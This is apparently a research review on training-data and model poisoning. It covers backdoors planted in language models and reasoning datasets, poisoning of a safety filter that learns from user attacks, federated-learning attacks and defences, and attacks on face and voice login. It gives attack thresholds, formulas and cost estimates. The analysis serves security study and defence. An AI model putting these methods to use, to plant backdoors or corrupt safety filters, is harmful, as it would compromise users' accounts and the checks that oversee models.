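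The explanation they propose is a matter of contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of writing number lists always occur together, so training can attach the German habit to either, and it attaches it mostly to the task. The clean data show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

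$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the values they chose for illustration, $a$ = 50 and $c$ = 1,500, the strength for 5,000 poisoned samples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean samples of the same kind. With only 500 poisoned samples, no amount of clean data can take it above 25%.

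So an attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned samples. In the experiment, the German habit appeared once there were about 500 poisoned samples alongside 100,000 clean ones. Clean data also helps only up to a point, because the effect weakened again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned sample.

The same thing happened in a small image classifier, which is closer to a face-recognition network. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch made the network misread other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%. In the patterned-glasses attack, photographs of people without the glasses might have the same effect. An operator who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could miss the backdoor.

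### Attacks reported as a share

Many papers give only the percentage of samples poisoned. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues poisoned a public set of 1,000 worked problems used to teach models to reason step by step. They altered the reasoning in some chemistry problems but left the questions and correct final answers unchanged. With ten altered samples (1%), a 14-billion-parameter model recommended a fictional textbook in 79% of its answers about where to study chemistry. With 20 samples (2%), the success rate exceeded 80%. A false belief about chemistry was harder to plant, with ten samples succeeding in 43% of cases.

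Results at one dataset size can't show whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the dataset, as with the voice accounts that Li and colleagues attacked. The same attack on a million samples might take ten poisoned ones or 10,000. Chaudhari and colleagues did poison 1% of a second dataset (200 of 20,000 samples) and reached 98%. But the goal there was to make a model use the wrong software library in its code, which is probably easier to learn, so the two experiments differ in task as well as size.

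*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also used a poisoning rate of 1%. The target was a safety filter that learns from attacks users have tried. The system rewrites each new attack into several variants, about three in the experiments, and trains the filter on them, so 18 malicious submissions were enough to poison about 1% of a training set of 6,000 samples. This made the filter reject every harmless multiple-choice question in one test. The paper also states that a single input can expand into hundreds of training samples, which would further reduce the number of submissions needed, but its experiments did not multiply the poison that much.

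There is more reason to accept a poisoning rate as reported when honest data contradict the attack. In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, even though the operator tried to remove unusual samples first. Halder and colleagues, who studied general damage to language models, also used larger poisoned shares than researchers use for backdoors.

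Poisoning may shift a model's opinions in a similar way. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted text into public discussions to make a model prefer one named entity over another, without using a trigger. Their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the attacker's choice 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. Fine-tuning removed much of the shift, and larger models kept a smaller share of it, under 15% at 709 million parameters and above. The attacker gains several percentage points for each tenfold increase in poisoned tokens, whereas a backdoor tends to go from failure to near-complete success within a narrow range.

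### From samples to accounts

None of these counts is a number of people. One person could publish all 250 documents, or 250 accounts could contribute one each. If an attack needs $k$ poisoned samples in the training set, each account may send $s$ samples, and each sample sent produces $p$ training samples on average, the attacker needs about

$$\frac{k}{s\,p}$$

accounts. For the safety filter, $k$ is about 54 and $p$ is 3, which gives the 18 submissions. A service that accepts one submission per account would force the attacker to use 18 accounts, and a service without a limit would let one account send them all.

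More often $p$ is below one, because an operator trains on only part of what users send. This can restore the protection that a fixed count seems to remove. Suppose a voice-login service receives ten recordings from each user, and an attack on its shared model takes 250 poisoned recordings. (That number comes from language models and may be quite different for voices.) The service trains either on every recording or on a million picked at random.

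| Users | Chance that a recording is picked | Accounts needed if the service picks a million | Accounts needed if it trains on everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 25,000 | 25 |

If the operator picks recordings at random, the attacker needs 0.025% of all accounts at either size, although the number of poisoned recordings in the training set stays the same. This protection depends on random picking, because an operator who prefers rare or difficult recordings, which are often the most useful for training, might pick the attacker's more often than others.

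Ratings of chatbot answers give an attacker less control than documents do. In a common method, people compare two answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Rando and Tramèr poisoned these comparisons but, according to Clarke and colleagues, could not plant a backdoor that worked on every kind of request with less than about 5% of them. One likely reason is that the poison has to survive two rounds of training. An ordinary user may need to poison an even larger share, because the company decides which answers to show and the user can only choose between them.

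The 5% is a share of comparisons, not accounts, and it may differ for a larger collection. If it stays the same, an attacker must supply 5,000 poisoned comparisons in a collection of 100,000. That takes 5,000 accounts if the company uses one comparison from each user, and 500 if it uses ten.

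## Simulations of training across many users' devices

When an operator picks its training data at random, an attacker's samples may not be picked. Federated learning repeats this random selection hundreds or thousands of times, choosing some of the users' devices for each training step. According to *Back to the Drawing Board*, Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning to predict words, Apple's Siri uses it to recognise speech, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. The evidence on poisoning comes from simulations in which one program runs the server and all the simulated devices. These simulations use standard research tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, and none involves a login system.

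### One round of training

At the start of a round, the server picks some clients and sends them the current shared model. Each client trains its copy on the data stored on the device, then sends back the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server averages these differences, adds the result to the shared model and starts again with newly picked clients. It leaves out devices that are too slow or lose their connection. In symbols,

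$$G_t=G_{t-1}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\Delta_i$$

where $G_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $\Delta_i$ is the change from client $i$, and $w_i$ is that client's share of the data in the round. If ten clients have equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 1/10.

If an attacker only puts false data on a device, the app still computes the change to the model in the normal way. With model poisoning, the attacker can send any change, and a plain average has no protection against that. For example, if nine honest clients would each raise one of the model's numbers by 0.1 and a tenth sends −1,000, the average change is −99.9.

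### How often the server picks an attacker

An attacker's device can do nothing in a round unless the server picks it. If $A$ of the $N$ clients are malicious and the server picks $n$, the probability that exactly $k$ of those are malicious follows the *hypergeometric distribution*:

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{A}{k}\binom{N-A}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the ways of choosing $k$ malicious and $n-k$ honest clients, and the denominator counts all the ways of choosing $n$ clients. With 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, and 10 picked per round, 58% of rounds contain no attacker and about one in 3,900 contains four or more.

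Many experiments ignore this and put a fixed number of attackers into every round. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many compromised clients that would take. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, they say an attacker must compromise 71 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four picked. They don't show their working, and the formula above gives 69 (a probability of 99.09%, against 98.88% for 68). The answer would be 71 if the server could pick the same client twice in a round. Either way, the attacker needs more than two thirds of all clients. By the same formula, a 99% chance of getting at least one picked still requires 36.

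Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds in a row has a 0.001% chance of happening when the server picks 10% of clients each round. That is the chance for one particular client. An attacker who controls five of 100 clients has about a 1.2% chance of having at least one picked in each of five given rounds, and an attacker who controls ten has a 13% chance. Long attacks are therefore more feasible than the calculation suggests, provided that one malicious client can carry on where another stopped.

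In a large population, the chance that a round of $n$ clients contains no attacker is close to $(1-a)^n$, where $a$ is the malicious share of all clients. This chance hardly depends on the size of the population. The table gives the share of rounds with at least one attacker for 50 clients per round, which is typical of simulations, and for 5,000, the top of the range *Back to the Drawing Board* gives for real systems.

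| Malicious share of clients | 50 picked per round | 5,000 picked per round |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39% | almost 100% |

An attacker who is absent from most rounds will still take part in some. With 50 clients per round and a malicious share of 0.01%, about 5 rounds in 1,000 contain an attacker, and the chance that none does is below 1%. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of malicious changes is

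$$\frac{T\,n\,A}{N}$$

Suppose a service trains for 1,000 rounds with 5,000 clients in each. An attacker with 250 devices would get about 1,250 changes into the model if the service has 1 million users, but only 12 or 13 if it has 100 million. As with recordings picked at random, the attacker needs more devices in a larger population, unless the larger service also trains for more rounds or uses more clients in each.

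### What a realistic share of attackers does to accuracy

Before 2021, papers on availability attacks typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, used all of them in every round and assumed that 20% to 50% were compromised. At that rate, an attacker on Gboard, which has about a billion installations, would need to control at least 200 million phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* challenged those assumptions and proposed far lower ceilings of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the app. These ceilings come from surveys and discussions with experts in federated learning, and nobody had measured what attackers control. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, so they probably knew such systems well, but they also had an interest in the result.

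The simulations had 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 picked per round. The accuracies come from the paper's introduction and are for plain averaging, without any defence.

| Task | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
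| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes from results like these that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems too strong for model poisoning, which reduced accuracy by 9 or 10 points on two of the tasks with one malicious client in 10,000. The paper itself calls a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a real service. It is also inconsistent about the handwritten characters, because its detailed results show a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning.

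The paper measures damage by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, which makes plain averaging look even better. It acknowledges that the shared model stops learning once the server picks a single model-poisoning client, so the figures show roughly how good the model had become before that happened. An operator who tests every version can return to the last good one, but would have to find or block the attacker before training could continue.

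The case for robustness is much better when the server uses a simple defence. The paper tested three:

- *norm-bounding* shrinks any change that is too large;
- *trimmed mean* looks at each number in the model separately and discards the highest and lowest proposed values;
- *Multi-Krum* discards changes that are far from most of the others.

At the realistic shares, no attack reduced performance by more than 1 point on any task. When 1% of clients sent poisoned changes, the drop was still below 1 point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned changes, performance did not drop under trimmed mean or Multi-Krum and dropped by less than 5 points under norm-bounding.

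The paper also recommends capping how much data each client may use. Each data-poisoning attacker in its simulations had 20,000 to 50,000 false samples, while an honest client had about 20 characters or 50 photographs. Training on more false samples changes the model more, so the cap makes the attack much weaker.

These results all concern availability attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* left out targeted attacks and backdoors, on the grounds that availability attacks affect every user, can go unnoticed for a long time and are harder to carry out. We can therefore learn little from the paper's low figures about a stranger who wants to pass as Ana.

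### Limits on the size of each client's change

Norm-bounding is the cheapest of the three defences, and its weaknesses matter for backdoors and fake accounts as well. The server treats each change as a long list of numbers and computes its length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length exceeds a limit $\tau$, the server replaces the change with

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\,\Delta$$

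With a limit of $\tau = 2$, the server divides a change of length 200 by 100 and leaves a change of length 1.5 alone. If all clients have equal weight, one attacker among $n$ clients can move the model by at most $\tau/n$ in a round.

Limiting the size of each update blocks an early backdoor attack called *model replacement*. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and sends $n(X-G)$. The server divides by $n$ when it averages, so if the honest changes are small, the shared model becomes almost exactly $X$ after one round. With a size limit, the attacker can move the model only slightly towards $X$ each round, so the attack takes many rounds.

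Choosing the limit is difficult because a tight one also shrinks honest changes, and the operator has to choose without knowing whether anyone will attack. Mozaffari and colleagues tested two limits on the small photographs, with 1,000 honest clients and then with 53 fake ones added, about 5% of the total. With a limit of 2.0, accuracy was 83.7% without an attack and 39.6% with one. With a limit of 0.5, it was 78.9% without an attack and 71.1% with one. The tighter limit therefore lowered accuracy by almost 5 points when there was no attack and raised it by more than 31 points when there was one.

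A fixed limit also becomes less effective as training goes on, because honest changes shrink once the model is nearly finished, while attackers can keep sending changes at the full permitted length. In a run of 2,000 rounds with 10% fake clients, Mozaffari and colleagues found that honest changes fell below the limit late in training, and that malicious ones had considerably more influence from about round 1,500. Suppose, as an invented example, that the limit is 0.5 and honest changes have shrunk to 0.1. Ten attackers among 100 clients would then supply 5 units of change and the 90 honest clients at most 9, so a tenth of the clients would have over a third of the influence. Lowering the limit during training would probably help.

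Limiting the size of each client's change does not limit how many clients an attacker can bring. It also does not restrict the direction of the changes, so many small changes towards the same backdoor can add up. If a share $a$ of clients always pushes in the same direction, their combined push over $T$ rounds is at most about $aT\tau$ on average, where $\tau$ is the largest change a single client may make. Over 1,000 rounds, that is $10\tau$ for 1% of clients and $0.1\tau$ for 0.01%. Honest training tends to reverse a push that lowers ordinary accuracy, but it may not remove a backdoor if no honest user has data that contradicts it.

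### Backdoors with few malicious clients

Chen and colleagues tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables, although not every attack suited every kind of data. They simulated 100 clients, between 1 and 10 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 of the 100 at random each round. The server used plain averaging without a defence, which seems to be common, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed had no listed protection against poisoning.

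The researchers compared two sets of conditions. Under ideal conditions, all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. Under practical conditions, the data varied between clients, slower devices trained less and some clients' changes to the model never arrived. The researchers also averaged the backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of training, because the rate in the final round can be high by chance.

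Several attacks worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions. Under practical conditions, the results depended heavily on the attack and the task:

- On hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase remained consistently effective, while three others did much worse at every number of malicious clients.
- On shopping records, an attack that divides its trigger among several clients reached a high success rate at one setting, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same setting, so an operator would have noticed.
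- On photographs, film reviews and news articles, several attacks still had high success rates.

Adding malicious devices sometimes made a backdoor less successful. An attacker who can't test the attack on the real system might therefore pay for more devices and get a worse result.

EdgeCase uses unusual inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. Neurotoxin, another of the six attacks, targets parts of the network that honest training seldom changes. Both exploit the same weakness as the patterned glasses that no honest user owns. But Neurotoxin was among the attacks that did badly on hospital records, so targeting those parts of the network isn't always enough.

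The lowest setting was a single malicious client, which made up 1% of the population. The server picked it in about one round in ten, or roughly 50 times in a run of 500 rounds. A phone at a service with 100 million users might take part once or never. An attacker there would need about a million phones to have the same influence. The experiment shows that backdoors can survive at shares well below the 20% that older papers assumed, but it doesn't show that a handful of accounts could plant one at a large service.

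The paper also doesn't give the triggers or the share of each malicious client's data that was false, which makes the attacks hard to compare with others. It leaves out its results on availability attacks too.

### What each malicious client costs

Mozaffari and colleagues estimate what an attacker would pay for a fake client and for a compromised one. They assume that an attacker can rent control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera or a router, for $1, and that only 1% of these devices have the target app and real user data. A fake client costs $1, because the attacker can install the app on any hacked device. A compromised client costs $100, because the attacker has to rent 100 devices to find one that already has the app and user data.

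The table gives their results when about 5% of clients were malicious and the server limited each change to a length of 2.0.

| Attack | Cost, characters | Accuracy lost, characters | Cost, photographs | Accuracy lost, photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake clients only | $179 | 1.44 points | $53 | 44.1 points |
| Mixed | $400 | 1.84 points | $100 | 61.5 points |
| Compromised clients only | $17,000 | 3.03 points | $5,000 | 73.7 points |

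For the handwritten characters, 179 fake clients did almost half as much damage as 170 compromised ones, at about a hundredth of the cost. The numbers differ because fake clients join the 3,400 honest ones, while compromised clients replace some of them. The same share of malicious clients did far more damage to the model trained on photographs. Compromised clients reduced it to guessing among ten kinds of object, and fake clients cut its accuracy by more than half.

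Fake clients have no real data, so on their own they can only push the shared model towards a random, useless one, and a server can often spot their odd changes. In the mixed attack, the attacker copies data from a few compromised devices and trains an image generator on it to produce new samples for the fake clients. The attacker uses these samples to compute what honest changes would look like, then sends changes that do as much harm as possible while still resembling them.

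This made the greatest difference against Multi-Krum, the defence that discards unusual changes. On the photographs, with 10% of clients malicious, the model lost 1.3 points to 112 fake clients, but 35.2 points to one compromised client and 110 fake ones, for almost the same price. The generator had very little data to learn from, since the compromised client had only one photograph of an aeroplane and none of three of the ten kinds of object. With five compromised clients the loss was 47.8 points, against 49.3 for 100 compromised clients at twenty times the price. The generator was essential, because the loss was only 6.5 points when the attacker instead gave the fake clients copies of the five clients' photographs.

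The hundredfold difference in price comes entirely from the assumption that 1% of devices have the app. If half of them had it, 170 compromised clients would cost $340 by the same formula and would be better value than the fake ones. A popular keyboard or bank app could be that widely installed, although a hacked phone may well cost more than a hacked camera. *Back to the Drawing Board* puts the price of a cheap phone at about $25.

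The cost of an attack also grows with the number of users. At 100 million users, a 5% share would take about 5.3 million fake clients, or $5.3 million at the assumed price. Compromised clients would cost $500 million, and the attacker would have to find 500 million hacked devices for sale. These prices don't account for checks that each client is a genuine phone running the genuine app, which operators can use to make fake clients harder to create.

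### Malicious clients that do not communicate

One argument against assuming a high share of malicious devices is that the attacker has to keep them in contact with each other, which is expensive and may alert firewalls. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack that doesn't require this contact. Malware could spread through a malicious app or software update, and each infected device would then poison the model on its own.

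The device first computes its honest change $\Delta$, then sends

$$\Delta-\mu\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

If the honest change has length 3 and $\mu$ is 5, the device sends a change of length 2 in the opposite direction, which makes the model unlearn. The attacker wants the largest $\mu$ that doesn't make the change look abnormal. Other attacks estimate this limit by comparing changes from several clients. XFED estimates it from the history of the shared model, assuming that the model's typical movement between rounds indicates how much honest clients differ. The devices all run the same code, so they act alike without coordinating.

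In most of the tests, 20% of clients were malicious. On shopping records with 10,000 simulated clients, the XFED attack cut accuracy from 75.1% to 4.4% under plain averaging and from 74.8% to 34.6% under Multi-Krum. On handwritten digits, it defeated five defences with just 5% of clients malicious, but that test had only 100 clients, all of which took part in every round.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. Their main results can't settle the question, because they assume 20% of participants are attackers, which is 2,000 times the maximum that *Back to the Drawing Board* considers realistic for model poisoning. The two papers also measure damage differently. XFED's figures are averages over the last tenth of training, so they include damage that the highest accuracy reached during training would hide.

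XFED weakens the argument from coordination, but the malware still has to break into every device and tamper with the app. Controlling 5% of 100 million phones would take 5 million successful infections. The attack also assumes that each device receives the shared model after every round. In a large deployment, the server sends the model only to the clients it picks, so most infected phones would receive a few scattered versions at best and might estimate $\mu$ badly.

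*FLTrust* held up best of the defences, with XFED lowering accuracy by less than 9 points in all of the main tests. The server computes its own change from a small set of trusted examples, 100 in these experiments, and gives more weight to clients whose changes point in a similar direction. A login service that has recorded consenting volunteers, as Apple did for Face ID, would already have such examples, but they have to be representative. With an unbalanced set, accuracy on the shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

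An attacker can also do harm with only genuine data. In *BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024), malicious clients trained mostly on the real examples that were hardest for the model. The resulting updates look like normal training, but they gradually make the model forget what it had learned from easier examples. With at most 10% of clients compromised, the attack reduced accuracy under FLTrust by as much as 9%. The paper points out that the attacker reads the data on the device but never alters it, so inspecting the samples would not expose the attack. However, the attacker must replace the part of the app that chooses samples, and anyone who can do that may also be able to tamper with the update directly.

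## Experiments on face and voice login

The federated-learning simulations all attacked a model that every client shares. An attacker who wants only Ana's account can attack her template instead. Researchers have attacked templates at enrolment and through updates. Others have planted backdoors in shared face and voice networks, which requires very different resources.

### How one template can accept two people

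Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, give a common rule for making a template. If $f$ is the network and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the enrolment recordings, the template is their average:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i)$$

The service accepts a new recording $x$ if the similarity between $f(x)$ and $v$ is above a threshold. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

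Suppose that all of Ana's recordings produce one list of numbers and all of the attacker's produce another, with the same length and at right angles to the first. If a share $p$ of the enrolment recordings comes from the attacker, the attacker's similarity to the template is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

and Ana's is the same expression with $1-p$ on top.

| Recordings replaced | Attacker's similarity | Ana's similarity |
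|---|---:|---:|
| 2 of 10 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

When five of the ten recordings come from each person, any threshold below 0.71 lets both people in. A threshold of 0.75 would keep both out, so Ana could no longer log in with her own voice. Voices that resemble each other score higher. If their similarity is 0.3, each has a similarity of 0.81 to the average. Real recordings of one person also vary, which lowers the figures for both people.

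Some systems keep every enrolment sample and compare each login with the closest one. One stored sample of the attacker's voice may then be enough to let the attacker log in, whatever the other nine contain.

### Replacing half of the enrolment samples

Cole and colleagues tested mixed enrolment on FaceNet, a face-recognition network from Google that turns a photograph into 128 numbers. They used a copy already trained on over 3.3 million photographs of other people, and they didn't poison that training. The new users came from two collections, one of 200 people mostly photographed against a white background and one of 158 celebrities in varied settings. They divided each collection into equal groups of victims, attackers and unaffected users, and enrolled each account with ten photographs.

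The attack succeeded more often as the attacker's share of the photographs grew. When half the photographs were the attacker's, the system recognised both the attacker and the victim more than 90% of the time in both collections. It sometimes recognised the attacker more reliably than the victim. The order of the photographs made no difference, and attackers who looked like their victims, such as brothers, had no significant advantage.

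Cole and colleagues suggest that the network extracts features the two faces share. The system may instead have just learned that one account contains two faces. Their plot of the converted photographs supports this simpler explanation, because the attacker's photographs tend to cluster separately from the victim's.

That would make the test easier than a real login. As the paper describes it, a classifier assigns each photograph to one of the enrolled users, and only the victim's account contains the attacker's face. A login service checks whether a photograph is close enough to one named user's template, and can reject it. The 90% might be lower under that rule, especially with a strict threshold.

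The researchers also tried the attack once on BioID, a commercial face-login app. A woman began to enrol, a man then enrolled his face in the same account, and afterwards both could log in. Nobody intercepted any data in this trial, and one pair of people is too few to estimate a success rate.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test with voices. They used two networks, Deep Speaker and a model from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), and replaced five of each victim's ten enrolment recordings with the attacker's. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker could then log in to the victim's account with his own voice.

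They also poisoned some of the networks beforehand by labelling the attacker's recordings with the names of 5% or 10% of the speakers in the training data. This was meant to make the network treat the attacker's voice as similar to many others, so that it could unlock many people's accounts. None of the later victims' recordings were used in training.

| Network | Training recordings | Success, 0% poisoned | Success, 5% poisoned | Success, 10% poisoned |
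|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deep Speaker | LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker | VoxCeleb2 | 93.7% | 95.3% | not reported |
| VGG | LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |
| VGG | VoxCeleb2 | 99.7% | 99.5% | not reported |

The attack worked between 88.0% and 99.7% of the time when the shared network wasn't poisoned. Poisoning the network too helped only on Deep Speaker, although the paper's text describes it as slightly helpful. On VGG, poisoning 10% of the training speakers made the attack fail more often. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper doesn't give the number of victims behind each percentage, and even with a thousand victims, chance could produce a difference of one or two points.

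The poisoned recordings may have partly cancelled their own effect. Within each relabelled account, they train the network to match the attacker's voice to the owner's. But training also teaches the network to separate different accounts, and the attacker's voice now appears in many of them. The network is therefore also trained to distinguish the attacker's voice from those same owners' voices, and even to distinguish between his own recordings in different accounts.

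If the share is what matters, the about 59 speakers who make up 5% of the LibriSpeech training set correspond to 5 million accounts at a service with 100 million users. Those 5 million accounts would raise the attacker's success rate by 1.5 percentage points on Deep Speaker and not at all on VGG. Li and colleagues may well be right that attackers will not control a large share of accounts, but the attack they tested doesn't require it, because replacing five recordings in one account produces nearly all of the attack's success.

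Li and colleagues tested replaced recordings with and without a poisoned network, but they didn't test a poisoned network with an untouched template. Their results therefore can't show how many accounts the master key would open by itself.

Both networks recognised speakers almost as accurately after poisoning as before. On LibriSpeech, with 10% of speakers poisoned, Deep Speaker's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.3% and VGG's from 98.9% to 98.6%. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would have seen nothing unusual on either network, though the attack had become less successful on VGG.

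Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, object that ten enrolment recordings are unrealistic, because deployed systems usually ask for one to three. This could matter a great deal if the system averages the recordings. With one recording, an attacker who replaces it locks Ana out, and she will probably complain. With three, the attacker cannot replace exactly half, and one of the two voices has a similarity of only 0.45 in the simplified case above. With four, the number Li and colleagues found that Alexa asked for, the attacker can again replace exactly half. The number of recordings matters much less if the system compares a login with the closest stored recording, because replacing one of three is then enough.

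Kamel and colleagues also object that the attacker needs access to the training pipeline. That applies to the relabelled speakers but not to the results in the 0% column, where the attacker needs access only to the victim's connection during enrolment. Whether that is realistic is a separate question.

### Changing a template after enrolment

An attacker who misses Ana's enrolment may still be able to change her template later. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated this for 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, using three face-recognition networks. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and physical access to the sensor, but can't see the stored template or alter the data the sensor sends.

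The attacker wears glasses with a coloured frame. A program calculates the colours so that, to the network, his face is partway between his own and the victim's. If the system accepts this face, it adds the face to the template, which brings the template slightly closer to the attacker. He then repeats the process with a new frame that makes the face more like his own. The attack counts as successful once the system accepts at least half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses.

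The number of steps depends strongly on how the system compares a new face with the template. The table gives the range across the three networks when the attacker knows the network and the system treats old and new samples alike.

| How the system compares faces | After 1 added face | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance to the average sample | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Distance to the closest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
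| A classifier trained on the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

An average moves slowly because it includes the ten enrolment photographs. When only the closest sample counts, each added face immediately extends the accepted region, regardless of the original ten. Giving more weight to recent samples helps a system follow a user who ages or grows a beard, but it also speeds up the attack on an average. With this weighting, the attack's success rate was 55–86% after three added faces.

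These template updates hardly affected the victims, because the system kept their original samples and continued to recognise them. In earlier work that Lovisotto and colleagues describe, the system discarded its oldest samples to make room for new ones. It rejected victims more than 40% of the time after five poisoned samples and more than 90% of the time after ten. A victim who can't log in is likely to enrol again, which removes the poisoned samples.

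The attack is much weaker if the attacker doesn't know the network. When Lovisotto and colleagues designed the glasses on one network and tried them on another, about 15% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks. Most of the failures happened because the system never accepted the altered faces, so more attempts with the same glasses would not have helped much. Even the 15% depended on the attacker first practising on the target system with photographs of other people, to learn how much a face could be altered before the system rejected it.

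The researchers added the glasses to photographs digitally, so their results don't include the effects of printing errors or changes in lighting, although the program was designed to allow for both. The networks they tested use ordinary photographs, whereas Face ID uses infrared and depth images, which a coloured frame might affect quite differently.

The poisoning count is low in all these attacks, and it doesn't depend on the size of the service. Ana's template contains the same few samples whether the bank has a thousand customers or 100 million.

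### Backdoors in the shared model

An attack on the shared model can let the attacker into many accounts at once. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the lowest number of poisoned photographs for a face-recognition model. The system assigned each face to one of the people in its training data, as an office might do to decide which doors an employee can open. With around 50 poisoned photographs in a training set of about 600,000 (about 0.008%), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each poisoned photograph contained the trigger and was labelled with the target's name.

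The trigger could be a physical object. In one demonstration, different people wore the same pair of ordinary reading glasses, and the system identified all of them as the target. Another version of the attack took just five poisoned samples but worked only for images very similar to one chosen picture.

Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. They had an insider in mind, since one dishonest member of the team collecting the photographs could add 50 of them. Because the training set had a fixed size, the experiment can't show whether 50 would still be enough among 60 million photographs, although the experiments on language models make that plausible.

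Their target had to be in the training data. The bank's supplier trained its network before Ana became a customer, so the data had no label with her name for the attacker to use. A backdoor in a system with templates has to work on people the network has never seen.

Zhai and colleagues tried two ways of doing this for voices, with 15% of the recordings poisoned. In the first, they attached the same sound to recordings of every training speaker, hoping that the network would match that sound to anyone. This mostly failed, because a network that learns to keep speakers apart can't easily place one sound close to all of them. The success rate was between 0% and 2.5% in three of four tests. In the fourth it reached 99.5%, but the network's ordinary error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, which an operator would probably notice.

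Their second method divided the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own sound. To break into an account, the attacker plays all 20 sounds and hopes that one matches. This worked against 45% to 63.5% of new speakers and raised the error rate by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A service that allows only a few failed attempts would stop many of these attacks before the attacker played the right sound.

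Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, built a backdoor that lets an attacker pass as any user by showing his own face. Their network takes two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. During training, they replaced one photograph in some of the pairs with a picture of the attacker and labelled those pairs as matches. The network learned to match the attacker with everyone, including people who enrol later. Poisoning 1% of the pairs was enough to create the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and that the network was 94% accurate on ordinary faces.

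This attacker controls training completely, as a dishonest company that sells face-recognition networks would. The 1% takes the attacker no added effort, and its main purpose is to keep the network accurate enough to sell. It is therefore a poor guide to how many accounts an outsider would need.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) attacked voice login in *MASTERKEY*, assuming the attacker had less control over training. The attacker publishes a collection of recordings, perhaps of accents underrepresented in commercial collections, and waits for a company to train on it. The trigger is a synthetic voice close to the average of all the training speakers. This voice is already fairly similar to everyone's, so the network has to change less than it would for an arbitrary sound.

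They tested six networks, poisoning 15% of every speaker's audio. With one common training method, the trigger opened every account on one of these networks and between 72% and 88% on the others. The share of audio that the attacker had to poison varied widely:

- On a network called D-Vector, the success rate fell from 100% to zero once the rate dropped below 9%.
- On ResNet-50 and AERT, it was still around 40% at a rate of 1%.
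- On VGG-M, it fluctuated between 43% and 87.5%, but the clean network had already accepted the trigger for 52% of users.

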